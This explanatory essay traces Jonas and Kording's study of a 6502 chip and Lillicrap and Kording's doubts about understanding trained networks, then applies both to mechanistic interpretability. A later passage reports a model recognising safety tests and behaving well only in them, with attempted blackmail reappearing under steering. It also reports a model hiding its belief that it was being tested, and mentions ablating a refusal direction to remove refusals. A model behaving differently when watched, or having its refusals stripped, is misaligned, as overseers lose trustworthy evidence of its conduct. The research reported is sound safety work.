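# Konrad Kording's microprocessor study and the debate over interpreting neural networks

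## What neuroscience methods revealed about a microprocessor

Konrad Kording is a German neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how the brain controls movement and how to analyse neural data. In 2017 he and Eric Jonas, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published an experiment in which they applied standard neuroscience analyses to an old computer chip, as if it were a brain. They then compared the results with what engineers know about the chip. The analyses revealed a lot of structure, some of it strikingly brain-like, but did not explain how the chip works.

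The study was about neuroscience, but its result also bears on artificial intelligence, because researchers now run similar analyses on large neural networks. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally; *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives "past tense" and "sentiment" as examples. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. To learn whether a network holds particular information, researchers train a *probe*, a simple model that reads the information out of the network's internal activity. To learn whether a part matters, they remove or silence it and see what changes. AI researchers call this *ablation*, and neuroscientists call it a *lesion*. *Tuning* is the pattern of inputs or events to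 which a single unit responds. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time from a long list.

Some of these are neuroscience tools under another name. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common kind of probe, the linear probe, as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of decoding brain activity. Neuroscience's difficulties carry over too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that neuroscience has repeatedly faced the question of what a given kind of observation lets researchers infer about a neural system.

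### Why a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) challenged a popular belief among neuroscientists that the field mainly lacks data, and that large enough recordings and good enough algorithms will lead to fundamental insight. Nobody could check this belief because of a circular problem, which Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, a page on his laboratory's website. Researchers need the data to tell whether their algorithms are useful, but they need tested algorithms to tell whether the data will be useful. They lacked ground truth, a correct account of the system known independently of the method being tested.

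The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik had a schoolteacher who advised testing any approach on a problem with a known solution. In the humorous but serious paper *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) applied this advice by imagining his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. They would obtain a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stopped the music. One laboratory would discover that the radio needs a long extendable metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that play without it but need a graphite object. After a long quarrel, someone would find the switch that decides which of the two matters. An engineer would probably recognise the objects as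 two aerials and the switch as a band selector. The biologists' findings would all be correct, and would sometimes allow a repair, such as when a part has visibly burnt out, but they would not help with a radio whose parts are only out of tune. Lazebnik blamed the lack of a precise, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits.

Jonas and Kording thought a radio was far simpler than a nervous system, so they looked for something more complex that people still understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in virtually identical form, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already stripped the casing from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from that wiring diagram tracks the state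 of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a level of detail neuroscientists don't have for a brain. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of running.

The study used three games as "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator ran ten seconds of each, more than 250 frames. The chip started each game up but nobody played, because the simulation was too slow and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick.

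### What would count as understanding it

Jonas and Kording considered several standards for understanding a system. Lazebnik's was the ability to fix a broken specimen. A related standard was the ability to describe a part's inputs, outputs and transformation so exactly that a synthetic part could replace it. They also used three levels of analysis, usually called Marr's levels, which they credit to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. These are the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For one small part of the chip, the problem might be to add two numbers, the algorithm to add them bit by bit and carry, and the physical parts a few dozen transistors.

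Jonas and Kording judged their results against the account that engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on the right internal parts, such as the arithmetic unit, which adds the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the cycle starts again. Each of these modules breaks down further, an adder into logic gates and a gate into transistors. This account makes clear what a good answer looks like but provides no way to score one, so Jonas and Kording, who already knew the answer, had to judge for themselves whether an analysis "came close".

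### Wiring and lesions

The first analysis used only the wiring diagram, or connectome, which a large community of neuroscientists dreams of having for whole brains. The result came from Jonas and Kording's *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). Their algorithm takes in which units connect and how far apart they lie, and sorts the units into types, so that the chance of a connection depends only on the two types and the distance. In the version that the 2015 paper spells out, the probability that a unit of type m connects to one of type n at distance d is

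p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ) / λ))

where μ is the distance at which connections between those two types become rare and λ sets how sharply they fall off. The algorithm works out the number of types by itself.

On the part of the chip that contains three registers, the clustering algorithm found one type made up of transistors that hold a digital state in step with the clock, two types that mostly invert signals, and another that governs how the registers exchange data with an internal bus. In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this as a success, since computer architects would recognise the types. In 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive". The two judgments are compatible, because the clusters are regularities in the wiring, but the authors used the original schematics to work out what they meant. Someone without the schematics would have had a map of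 clusters, on a chip with only one physical kind of transistor, and no method for working out from it what a register does. Jonas and Kording stress that the wiring diagram itself was still useful, since they could not have simulated the chip without it.

Next they lesioned the chip. For each transistor in turn they forced its input high, so that it stayed switched on, started each game and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first frame. In 1,565 cases all three games still started. In 1,560 cases none did. Of the remaining transistors, about a tenth of the total, 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, presumably a small slip.)

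The 186 transistors are easy to misinterpret. The 6502 came out in 1975, before all three games, so its engineers cannot have set aside a transistor for any of them. Its transistors implement small general functions, such as adding two bits, which any program may use. Yet if removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong from starting but not Space Invaders or Pitfall, the usual logic of lesion studies implies that the transistor is uniquely necessary for Donkey Kong, and one might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording do not trace individual cases, but this illusion could arise if Donkey Kong's start-up code uses an instruction that the other two games do not reach before their first frame. Every transistor that matters only for that instruction would then look specific to Donkey Kong, until someone loaded a fourth game that also uses the instruction.

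The 1,565 harmless lesions were tested with only three start-up sequences and one kind of fault, so it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors are dispensable. Some may well be essential to a program nobody ran. Ablation in neural networks can mislead in a similar way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that redundant pathways can make a feature the network uses look dispensable.

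Lesion data has some value, but it is far from an explanation. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the gulf between knowing a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how it helps compute is "incredibly vast". He and Kording thought the same experiment would have told them much more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster sketches a procedure that might work. An experimenter would drive one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with small groups until the logic gates became clear, then impose inputs on whole modules such as an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to fit the modules together. This is plausible for a chip, but as Benster says, nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules to find.

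### Recording from the chip

For the other five analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and studied its activity. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike" to make the data resemble recordings from neurons.

They first looked for tuning by comparing each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They used Space Invaders because its brightness values were the most evenly spread. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, like textbook cells in the visual system, and others had more complicated curves. The paper shows five of them, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors were more active at some stages of the game than at others, and that the screen's brightness also differed between those stages.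 Tuning is ambiguous in neurons too, since a neuron can be tuned to a quantity because it computes that quantity or because it is upstream or downstream of the computation.

To study correlations, Jonas and Kording took 64 transistors with roughly average activity during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders and recorded which ones spiked together. Almost any two transistors looked nearly independent. But shuffling the data to simulate real independence gave quite different numbers of transistors spiking together, so the group was strongly coordinated in a way the pairs did not reveal. Researchers have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong group correlations in real neurons, and often expect it to give insight into how neurons interact. The chip's statistics look remarkably similar even though its transistors interact in very simple ways, so finding this pattern in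 a system cannot reveal much about how the system computes.

Local averages gave the most brain-like results. Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the summed activity of many nearby neurons, so Jonas and Kording summed the switching within five regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong, then smoothed the result. The signals showed rhythms that differed between regions, and their power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists interpret that fall-off as a sign that the brain sits near a critical point between order and disorder, and regional rhythms as clues to how areas communicate. On the chip, the particular frequencies are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording admit they expected much sharper peaks, which suggests that even people who know how a processor works have poor intuitions about what its activity should look like.

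They then used the regional signals to estimate which parts of the chip influence which, by a method called Granger causality. It fits two models to a signal Y. One predicts Y from its own past:

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t−k) + error

and the other adds the past of a second signal X:

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t−k) + Σ b_k X(t−k) + error

If the second model predicts clearly better, X "Granger-causes" Y. (Jonas and Kording used a variant that also takes the other regions into account.) Some of the resulting arrows correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects arithmetic results. But in Donkey Kong the method found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. This may be the most uncomfortable of the seven results, because a mixture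 of true and false arrows looks reasonable, and only someone with the circuit diagram can tell them apart.

Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed the whole chip at once. They compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors over 100,000 time steps with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. One table holds a few activity patterns over time, and the other shows how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

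So the method did recover real variables, helped by a favourable choice of settings. But a clock and a read-write signal reveal very little about how the chip processes information, and the researchers recognised them only because they had a list of known signals to compare with. Of the seven analyses, this one is the most similar to the sparse autoencoder, which also describes activity as a combination of parts, though with many more parts and only a few in use at a time. Sparse autoencoders also need something to compare their results with. *Sparse Transformer* points out that without ground truth, one cannot verify whether the features are genuine or artefacts of the reconstruction.

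### Limits and the recommendation

Jonas and Kording acknowledged several limitations that could have affected their results. They studied the processor while it was starting up three games, which exercises only part of what it can do. They ran no custom code to isolate one function, partly because neuroscientists have no equivalent for an animal. They used classic methods and allowed that newer ones might do better. Converting transistor states into spikes may also have introduced artefacts. Brains differ from chips in being noisy, massively parallel and products of evolution, and Jonas and Kording urged scepticism about generalising from chips to brains. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski pressed this doubt much harder in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*.

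Jonas and Kording did not think the differences between the chip and a brain excused the methods' shortcomings. The chip is deterministic, small and open to any manipulation, and it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Most of this ought to make the chip easier to understand. They saw little reason to expect analyses that fell short on the processor to be more meaningful on a brain. This argument seems to justify placing the burden of proof on those who use the methods on brains. It is weaker as a prediction that the methods will fail there, because a method could in principle depend on some property that brains have and chips lack, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

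Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on complex man-made systems whose workings are already known, such as the processor, before trusting them on a brain. They also wrote that it would have helped to have experiments that separate one computation from the rest, analysis methods that look for hierarchy, and better theories. If they had started from the knowledge that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Ablation can likewise reveal more when it tests a specific guess than it did on the chip, where they disabled every transistor without a guess about any of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, presents ablation in neural networks as a test of a mechanism that the researcher has already proposed. The hard part is then proposing the right mechanism, and Jonas and Kording warned that for a brain the number of candidates is enormous.

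Jonas and Kording mentioned the methods then available for showing what an artificial neural network's units respond to, but judged that networks more complex than image classifiers were still completely opaque. They tentatively concluded that if the brain learns by anything like the gradual error correction that trains artificial networks, it may be hard to understand for the same reason.

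## Kording's view: learning rules can be understood, trained networks perhaps not

Two years later Kording returned to this suspicion in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), this time focusing mainly on artificial networks. He wrote it with Timothy Lillicrap, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the Go program AlphaGo. They argued that people understand how to make a neural network far better than they understand the network that results, and that brains are probably similar. They advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

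### The argument from compression

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the network's architecture, a loss function that scores its errors, and a learning rule that adjusts the connections to reduce those errors. Students learn this in an ordinary course. Training then produces millions of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections. Researchers can read every weight and follow every step of arithmetic, so in one sense they have a complete description of the network. But they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the numbers.

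According to Lillicrap and Kording, trained networks lack a compact description, meaning one short enough for a person to grasp and complete enough to reproduce what the network does. They consider compactness necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far, because it lets people do more with what they understand. Someone who grasps the learning code can adapt it to new problems, while someone given only the trained weights, with no idea how learning works, can do little with them except the original task.

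Lillicrap and Kording use games to show that some skills can be reduced to a few rules and others may not be. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for judging a position in Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. They put the number of reasonably probable Go games at about 10^1600, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. A fact that rules out half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7, so it hardly helps. They also think the rules of good Go play are "heavy tailed", meaning that however many rules a player has learned, within reason, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

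A huge number of possible games doesn't by itself show that a game has no short strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. With large heaps the number of possible games is astronomical, but one short rule about the binary digits of the heap sizes gives perfect play. The better evidence about Go is that people have looked hard for short rules and have not found enough of them to account for good play.

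Lillicrap and Kording argue that a capable network gets most of its information from the world, and the world is complicated. In their example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network with human-like abilities would need to store a similar amount. Short models do work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

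There was also some experimental evidence. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. As of 2019, this method did not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and nobody could make sense of that many numbers either. Even networks that recognise handwritten digits, a much easier task, were hard to translate into a form that people can understand. These results show what the techniques of the time could do but don't establish a lower limit, and Lillicrap and Kording noted a possible exception to the ImageNet figure.

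Lillicrap and Kording finally extend the argument to brains. Experience changes the brain's connections, so these also store information about a complicated world. Anything innate has to fit in the genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant. They therefore hope that scientists can understand how genes set up a brain and its learning rules, even if nobody can ever communicate what an adult brain has learned.

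The figures don't firmly support this contrast. The genome's six billion bits are 750 megabytes, hundreds of times the estimate for language. The learned part is larger only if people also know a great deal about each kind of object, and Lillicrap and Kording's guesses for that range from a few bytes to megabytes. Their case depends more on the assumption that most of the genome has nothing to do with brains, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

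### Why they reject the comparison with a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for something between a list of every connection and a description of the learning rule. There is a precedent in physics, where a few variables such as temperature and pressure predict the behaviour of a gas very well, even though nobody can write down the state of every atom. Perhaps similar variables exist for the activity of billions of neurons.

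Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading. The atoms are all alike, so swapping two of them changes nothing important, and averages over all of them are enough to make good predictions. Past events also soon stop affecting the atoms. A neuron may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect events as far back as the animal's birth, so averaging over neurons can discard much of what the animal has learned. They add that a mid-level model that recognised objects as well as a brain does would have to contain the brain's knowledge of objects, so it would no longer be compact. They accept rougher models for narrower purposes, such as predicting eye movements.

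This seems right about averages, but averaging is only one way to get a short description. The transistors in the MOS 6502 are not interchangeable either, yet engineers can describe the chip briefly because someone who knows what a module does can ignore what happens inside it. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this possibility, mentioning strong modularity, approximate linearity and high noise as properties that might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

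### What they left open, and what Kording has said since

Lillicrap and Kording did not claim to have proved that trained networks are beyond understanding. They thought someone might find an "intermediate language" that describes them. If it were useful, a programmer could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training a network. They also thought the task might be impossible, in which case they wanted researchers to look for a proof. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay mentions formal proofs of some aspects of the difficulty of understanding brains in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022), but such results fall well short of showing that no useful description exists. The third possibility Lillicrap and Kording raised was that humans will never understand such a network but a superhuman AI could.

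Despite the chip study, Kording thought artificial networks were worth studying. He and Lillicrap considered an image network far easier to study than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment on it. They suggested trying to understand such networks "in tight analogy with microprocessors".

By 2019, researchers had visualised parts of networks, removed units and searched for inputs that fool them, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with this work would say it gave a good understanding of AlexNet (an image classifier), AlphaGo or OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They also judged the methods far from useful for improving a network's performance, which was probably too harsh even then. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a method for tracing a network's decisions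 and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. Still, a designer can make a useful change from one small insight, so such cases do not contradict Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the networks were poorly understood.

Kording's more recent remarks have been about neuroscience. In October 2025, he responded on social media to a study from Earl Miller's laboratory at MIT, which had found a rotating wave of brain activity after a distraction (Kording, 2025). He thought people who stress circles in this kind of analysis were "emphasizing the wrong thing". Such analyses use dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many neurons in a few curves. If the activity varies smoothly in time and space, the leading curves tend to be slow sine and cosine waves, and plotting a sine against a cosine draws a circle. A circle may therefore result simply from smooth activity.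 This is close to his complaint about the chip's brain-like rhythms.

In an October 2026 Substack post, *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording disputes a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet. (A quietist in philosophy declines to offer a theory on some disputed question.) No direct comment by Kording on interpreting today's large language models has been found, so the 2019 remark about GPT-2 is the closest available.

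### Does an explanation have to be compact and complete?

Lindsay considers the view that artificial networks are too distributed to have a simpler description. She grants that a satisfying one isn't guaranteed for every trained network, but she thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values, for brains as well as for networks. Lillicrap and Kording could accept this without changing their conclusion, because a distilled network with 100,000 parameters is already much shorter than one with millions, and people still can't read it.

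Lindsay raises a more serious challenge. She thinks neuroscientists usually want something near the algorithm in Marr's levels, meaning a simplified series of steps that leaves out most of the detail but lets people reason about the system and predict the results of new experiments. Her example is the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that recognises objects. One popular account describes it as "untangling" images. Patterns of activity from different views of the same object start out mixed up with patterns from other objects, and each area makes them easier to separate. This account cannot be used to recognise objects, so it fails Lillicrap and Kording's test, but researchers can derive predictions from it about each area and check them. The main disagreement seems to be whether an explanation has to work as a substitute for the system.

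The fact that a network contains a lot of information does not show that its workings are complicated. A telephone directory has no short summary, but it is easy to understand because a single rule covers how to use every entry. A network's facts about balloons might likewise be incompressible while its way of storing and retrieving them is simple. The 6502 is a bit like this, since the textbook account of the processor is short and doesn't cover the programs it runs, such as Donkey Kong. Trained networks may not separate so neatly into a mechanism and the information it uses, since nobody designed them to.

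### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

For years the most ambitious goal in mechanistic interpretability was a full account of how a trained network works, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording doubted anyone could reach. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was the first to announce the change, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods first and judges progress by success on concrete tasks.

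The team was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own, and wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. One obstacle is superposition, the overlapping storage of many features in the same units. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers ablate one part, which makes the result harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity with a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Newer models also call tools and work over many turns, so there is more computation to explain.

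Google DeepMind illustrates the new approach with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. They subtracted the pattern while the model ran, a technique called steering, and the misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

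An explanation can be useful without being complete. But without a fuller account, it is hard to rule out that steering might cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind calls side effects a core difficulty. Several other steering patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in the test scenarios, so the researchers had to investigate further.

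A single behaviour may also have a short description even if the whole network has none. For example, one hypothesis is that a single direction in a language model's activity, meaning one pattern across its units, controls whether the model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Google DeepMind cites this hypothesis as one that researchers can test by intervening. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request. Recognising one presumably draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, so Lillicrap and Kording's argument may well apply there.

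In another project, researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step in writing, with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When the base model was made to continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. The researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but could not identify when to. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, and this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project follows Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning, but it also suggests that what a network has learned can sometimes be easy to state, at least when that means what one round of training added.

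Anthropic's team announced its own change a year after Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that a complete account has proven difficult, but much of it is a growing need for the team's work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

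Both moves partly fit the 2019 argument, because researchers with much better tools than those of 2019 tried for a complete account, did not get one, and made it a lower priority. However, the obstacles Google DeepMind lists are mostly technical and do not include the world being incompressible. The team also says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment.

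Lillicrap and Kording's positive advice, to focus on objectives, learning rules and architectures, fits less well. Both teams still do much of their work inside trained models because they need answers about particular ones. Someone could know all of Sonnet 4.5's training code and still not know whether the model behaved well only because it had detected that it was being tested. The approaches do overlap to some extent. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and in one project that Google DeepMind supervised, researchers removed the internal patterns for unwanted concepts during training so that the model would not learn from a misleading cue present in every example.

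*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that may be the closest thing yet to the "intermediate language". One language model turns an activation, the list of numbers that encodes the studied model's internal state at some point, into a written description. A second model turns the description back into an activation, and the two are trained to recover the original. A short text that allowed an accurate reconstruction would be a fairly complete description of that state.

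But both models start as copies of the one under study, so the text may be complete only for a reader who already has everything that model has learned. The text also describes a state, not the computation that produces the next state, so it does not meet Lillicrap and Kording's test, which requires that a programmer could build a network from it. The method is still useful. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods.

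A network's parts may also have short descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the neurons of language models "concisely describable". But with a sentence or two for each of millions of neurons, a description of the whole network would be too long for anyone to keep in mind at once. Someone who wants to explain one behaviour may need only a small part of that description.

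## Why trained networks may be easier to read than a chip

The most direct reply to the chip study is *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog essay by a neuroscientist (an LLM is a large language model). The neuroscientist finds the original paper thought-provoking but considers a microprocessor a misleading stand-in for a brain, because neuroscience methods have worked better on brains. Researchers have used them to find "Jennifer Aniston neurons", cells that respond to one particular celebrity, and to erase specific memories in animals. The neuroscientist thinks such methods also work far better on artificial networks than they did on the 6502.

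The proposed reason is that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. The 6502's designers did not think about Donkey Kong's barrels and ladders, and the game's programmers hardly thought about transistors. Both groups relied on a fixed interface, the chip's instruction set. This separation lets one chip run many different programs, but it also means a transistor's activity reveals little about the game.

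Training doesn't separate a network's levels in this way. It starts from random weights and changes them gradually. At each step an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the network's error and nudges it in a direction that reduces the error. Nobody can rebuild one part from scratch behind a stable interface, or as the author puts it, "Learning does not refactor." The author suspects that this process ties a network's internal parts to the things it deals with. If so, correlating those parts with inputs and behaviour makes sense in a network even though it is nearly pointless in a chip. The essay frames this in terms of mutual information, which for a unit's activity U and some property of the world W is

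I(U; W) = H(W) − H(W | U)

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W and H(W | U) is the uncertainty that remains once U is known. The author expects more of it in brains and trained networks than in processors.

Suppose one transistor in the 6502's adder switches on whenever two bits produce a carry. Within a fraction of a second, the adder might compute the position of a barrel, then a score, then a memory address. The transistor signals a carry each time, but what that carry means for the game depends on the program.

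For comparison, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The neuron promotes the word "John", both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. On an input x, a neuron like this adds

a(x) · w

to the model's running internal state, where a(x) is how strongly the neuron fires and w is a list of numbers fixed by training. No separate program gives w a new meaning from one moment to the next. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model's layers. They were not replying to Jonas and Kording, but their result is what one would expect if the objection about separated levels is right.

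A comparison by Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, strengthens the objection. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Donkey Kong's code was in memory, outside the 3,510 transistors that Jonas and Kording analysed. They were therefore studying the machine, whereas someone who examines a trained network's weights is studying the program.

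The essay presents this explanation as a guess, and its author asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. But the 6502 may be hard to read mainly because it is general-purpose, rather than because it wasn't trained gradually. Atari's original Pong machine had no processor or program. Instead, its engineers wired up circuits for the ball, the paddles and the score. Recordings from those circuits would presumably track the game quite well, although nobody trained them.

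That would be less reassuring about language models, which are also partly general-purpose. The essay itself mentions induction, in which a model that has seen word A followed by word B earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again, even if it never saw either word in training. A unit that helps with this resembles part of an adder, because it performs a general operation on whatever words the text contains. Correlating its activity with topics might reveal very little.

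### Which advantages go beyond access

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the practical advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains. It does not discuss chips, so it bears on the question only indirectly. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. They have every connection and its strength, and they can silence or edit any part. They can also all study the same network, so people at different institutions know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a car detector.

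Jonas and Kording had nearly all of this for the chip, including the "ability to perform arbitrary experiments", but it was not enough to explain how the chip worked. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) similarly says that language models provide data any neuroscientist would envy, but that the data "don't add up to an explanation". Access therefore can't explain why a network would be easier to read than a chip.

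Another advantage Olah lists is weight-tying, in which designers force many neurons to share the same weights. In many image networks, each neuron has copies that detect the same pattern in other parts of the picture, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. This is a big advantage over a brain but not over the microprocessor, which has only 3,510 transistors.

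Feature visualisation looks more promising. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, ∇a(x) is the direction of change that raises the neuron's activity fastest, and η is the step size. If a fully formed dog's head appears, the neuron detects dogs' heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes. Olah values the method because it helps to separate causes from correlations, since whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. He cautions that the constraints researchers place on the image also affect what appears.

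This kind of causal test depends on more than access. It works because a network's response changes smoothly with its input, whereas a transistor is either on or off and a small change to a program often breaks it. A similar test might have shown that the chip's tuning curves for pixel brightness were misleading.

Ablation can also be more informative in a network than on the chip. Olah cites 2020 work by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, who ablated certain features of an agent trained by trial and error and made it blind to one enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. The chip had no part that stood for an enemy, so a lesion could not have had this effect by removing such a part.

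### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even if training ties a network as a whole to the world, its individual neurons may not be the right parts to study. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented polysemantic neurons as a difficulty for the field and suggested an explanation called superposition.

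In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activities. For example, two neurons can represent three features along directions 120° apart. If only one feature is present, it measures 1, its full strength, and each of the others measures cos 120° = −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If two are present together, they interfere, and each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere.

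The features that share a neuron would then be a more or less arbitrary mixture, and labelling neurons one at a time would be hopeless. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the separate features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. For example, two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but both neurons will still respond to both features if the features' directions lie at 45° to the neuron axes.

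Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original examples and is now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, has since concluded that he and his colleagues misread them. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The idea was introduced with the example of a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with that structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he thinks the neuron that fired for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

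Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames weak tools and architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow". Designers have since changed network architectures to help deep layers learn. He reports that with these changes, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easily interpretable.

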